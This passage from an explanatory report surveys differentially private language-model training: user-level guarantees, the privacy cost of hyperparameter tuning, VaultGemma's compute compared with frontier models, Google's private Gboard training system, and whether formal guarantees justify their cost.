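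The best use of compute was to sample more users. At ε = 4, it was better to raise the number of users per step to 512, with one example each, before taking a second example from any user. Earlier experiments designed for phones had used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss with 4,096 users and 64 examples each, for about the same compute.

Charles and colleagues' second dataset contains 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, and they treated each website as a user. This was too few users, so they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many, and the reported ε does not hold for the real dataset. They also shuffled the data but calculated the privacy guarantee as if they had sampled it randomly, and they warn against doing this when reporting guarantees for sensitive data.

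Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on two smaller datasets in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. One contained emails from the energy company Enron, with each sender as a privacy unit. The median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. The other contained book summaries, with each book as a unit. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), and the number of units is calculated from the dataset sizes.

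| Dataset | Units | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | about 18,000 senders | 33.36 | 30.98 | 28.32 | 18.64 |
| Book summaries | about 184 books | 27.29 | 27.15 | 27.02 | 24.12 |

Even at ε = 8, the email model was far worse than the one trained without noise. On the book summaries, changing ε from 1 to 8 made almost no difference, probably because 184 units are too few to train well at any of these noise levels.

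Chua and colleagues also checked whether a method with the best known theoretical guarantee would help. It adds less noise when users' gradients are close together. To beat the simpler method, it needed the distance between gradients to be less than a tenth of the clipping norm, but in their data the distance was about equal to the clipping norm.

### Records with several owners

A user-level guarantee also requires deciding whose data each record is. An email belongs to its sender and recipients, and a group chat belongs to everyone in it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines user-level privacy for such data. The trainer first has to choose a subset of the records in which no person appears more than a set number of times.

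If each person may appear in at most one training record, and the data contain an email from Ann to Bob and another from Bob to Carol, the trainer can keep only one email because Bob appears in both. Either Ann or Carol then contributes nothing, despite being under the limit. A higher limit keeps more of the data but requires more noise. Ganesh and colleagues found that a simple greedy rule for choosing records was competitive with more elaborate ones in most settings.

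Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* that existing methods for limiting each user's contribution to a dataset process records one at a time, which takes too long for very large datasets. In their alternative, many machines work in parallel on behalf of the users. Each user proposes records in rounds, and a record enters the dataset only if all its owners have proposed it. Neither approach works for most web text, because its owners are unknown.

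### Paying for the search

DP-SGD has more settings to tune than ordinary training, and the best values differ from those that developers know from experience. Every trial uses compute and, strictly speaking, also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the best settings depend on the data. If one person's unusual record makes a higher learning rate perform best, publishing that learning rate reveals something about the record. Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that choosing settings from non-private runs can leak private information in this way.

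They also proved that the leak is modest under certain assumptions, provided that every trial is itself private. Their work extends a 2019 result by Liu and Talwar, which is easiest to follow for guarantees with δ = 0:

1. Choose a random setting, train with an ε guarantee, and record the score.
2. Stop with probability γ. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Publish only the best model, and keep the number of trials secret.

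Let p be the chance that a single trial produces a particular model, and h the chance that a single trial beats it. If p is small, the chance that this model is the one published is about

γ·p / (γ + (1 − γ)·h)²

Adding or removing one record changes p and h by a factor of at most e^ε each. Since p appears once and the bracket containing h is squared, the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). The search is therefore 3ε-differentially private, however many trials it runs. With a fixed number of trials K, the chance is about K·p·(1 − h)^(K−1). Each of the K factors could then change by a factor of e^ε, so the bound would grow with K.

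For a total of ε = 3, every trial, including the one that produces the final model, has to run at ε = 1, which still raises the loss considerably. With ten million units, the scaling law predicts a loss of 3.73 at ε = 1 and 2.81 at ε = 4, the next value in the table.

Later work has reduced the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, start from the accuracy a developer needs and look for the smallest privacy budget that reaches it. Their guarantee depends on which model the developer releases. Searching over settings, including ε, at most doubles the original budget.

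*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) counts its hyperparameter search toward the privacy budget. The researchers chose only the learning rate privately, from a small grid, and fixed the other settings beforehand. They reserved half the budget, measured in μ, for this choice. Here μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart. Because budgets in μ add as squares, using half on the search leaves about 87% for the final run. This implies that the final run needs about 15% more noise than it would without the search.

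Most research papers leave the privacy loss from hyperparameter search out of ε. Dm and colleagues ran 100 trials for each optimiser. If all 100 had used ε = 4 and someone had published every result, the total would be about ε = 67 at δ = 10⁻⁵, by the formula of Sander and colleagues. Publishing only a few chosen settings almost certainly reveals much less, but without private selection there is no proof of how much less.

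Tuning can also weaken privacy without changing ε. According to *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), developers who tune for accuracy at a fixed ε tend to choose larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, and all three made the measured privacy worse. The paper recommends limiting measured leakage as well as ε, at least where the risks are well understood.

For a large model, compute limits hyperparameter tuning before privacy does. Twenty trials at VaultGemma's scale would take 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025), Ganesh and Charles write that training many models just to find the best limit on examples per user was infeasible for them. With example-level sampling, they instead set the limit at the median number of examples per user. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) tries to remove the learning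 rate as a setting, so that a single run is enough.

### The distance to frontier models

VaultGemma is far smaller than the largest non-private models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, estimated in 2026 that xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run.

| Run | FLOPs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run behind the private scaling law | at most 3 × 10²⁰ | calculated from its settings |
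| VaultGemma | 3.2 × 10²³ | calculated from its settings |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | estimate by Epoch AI |

Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as VaultGemma. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap equals roughly four and a half years of growth. The true gap is probably larger by now. Many developers no longer disclose their compute, and Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from benchmark scores.

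Nobody can confidently predict the result of a private training run at Grok 4's scale. At VaultGemma's 53,000 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of roughly 40 billion parameters, compared with about 2 trillion under the non-private rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The private model would process about 2 quadrillion tokens, or 160 passes over VaultGemma's dataset, while VaultGemma, the only large test of the scaling law, made four passes. It would also be 50 times larger than any model McKenna and colleagues trained. VaultGemma is good evidence that the law holds at about a thousand times the compute of the original runs, but little evidence that it holds at 1,600 times more compute than that, especially with so many passes over the data.

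Ganesh and Charles study fine-tuning partly because the extra computation "might be unaffordable for full LLM training".

### What is in production

The best-documented private models in everyday use are small. Google trains the language models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard, on text from people's phones. These models help correct typing errors, complete words and suggest the next one. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for training them. The largest model trained with this system so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

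In the old system, phones calculated gradients themselves, but only when they were charging, on WiFi and not in use, so the server had to take whichever phones were available. In the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. The server can decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the server's operator cannot read. Only one published program can use each upload, and outsiders can read that program to check how it adds noise.

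Collecting all the uploads before training also improves privacy, because the server can space out each phone's contributions, which suits the correlated noise that Google uses. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, and then for the models that Google tested on users. The approximate ε is for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
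| Most rounds that used the same phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of a phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier σ for the same guarantee | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy budget of the tested model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Approximate ε of the tested model | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time of the tested model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) expresses the privacy budget as a single number, which corresponds to η² in Sander and colleagues' formula. Google reports a threefold reduction in this number, which lowers ε by a little under half.

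Google compared the new model with the existing one in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed at about the same speed and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often with both models, so the new model's stronger privacy guarantee did not noticeably affect them. Because both models were trained privately, the test does not show how either compares with a model trained without privacy.

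Daly and colleagues' results could probably be improved. They tried only one configuration per model and suggest using the private scaling law to find better ones. They also have not yet used random sampling to strengthen the privacy guarantee, because the operator can see which uploads each round uses. Much larger models would probably need GPUs inside the sealed environment and faster connections between machines.

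There is less evidence of other production use. Ganesh and Charles say Google has studied DP-SGD extensively for advertising models and synthetic data generation, but they don't say that such models run in live products. Sinha presented cloud tools that companies can use to fine-tune their own models privately, audit them and deploy them. Grigorenko and colleagues describe code suggestions tailored to a user or project as a possible application of their method, not an existing product.

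### Whether the guarantee is worth its price

On one reading, private training is an engineering problem that is gradually being solved. Better accounting made example-level sampling usable for protecting users. Google's keyboard team reduced the privacy budget and the training time at once. The slowdown per step is much smaller than it was a few years ago, and a training run of VaultGemma's size uses a smaller share of the industry's compute every year.

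The number of people in a dataset does not grow fivefold a year, however. A company with ten million users will still have about ten million when processors are cheaper. Better methods can extract more from each person's data, and pretraining on public text leaves less to learn from the private data but does not protect the public text.

The other possible explanation is that most developers have little reason to train privately. VaultGemma took far more compute than Gemma 3 1B and is a weaker model. Developers bear these drawbacks, while the benefit goes mainly to the people in the training data, who cannot see the difference. Developers can address the most visible privacy failures with less compute by filtering out text that looks like a telephone number or a password, and by deduplicating the data, which removes the repeated passages that models are most likely to memorise.

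Filtering and deduplication give no bound on the remaining privacy risk. A filter can miss a named person's diagnosis written in ordinary prose, and deduplication does not protect an unusual record that appears only once. Developers can also combine deduplication with differential privacy, whose guarantee is weaker for repeated text.

A privacy guarantee is also less useful if nobody can check it. Ge, Qu and colleagues point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) that noise makes a model worse, so a company has an incentive to reduce the noise while still claiming protection. They cite a report that Apple had configured one component of its privacy system with differential privacy switched off.

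Cryptographic proofs that training followed the rules can take over 1,000 times as long as the training, even for models with 10 million parameters. Running everything in a sealed processor without graphics processors took 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary private training of language models. Ge and colleagues let ordinary graphics processors calculate the gradients, while a sealed processor adds the noise and recalculates a random sample of the work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to private training time. The check reliably catches a trainer who cheats often, but it can miss a few altered steps. In their tests, cheating in fewer than 50 steps gained the trainer little or nothing.

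The guarantee would be more valuable to a regulator if it were easier to check, and Ge and colleagues note that privacy laws and guidelines increasingly recommend differential privacy. But a developer's gain from the guarantee still depends on the alternative to private training. Ganesh and Charles treat differential privacy as a precondition for using private data, and argue that imperfect information from it is better than none. For messages typed on a phone, the alternative may be not to train on them. For web text, developers already train without a guarantee, so adding one only makes the model worse and more expensive.
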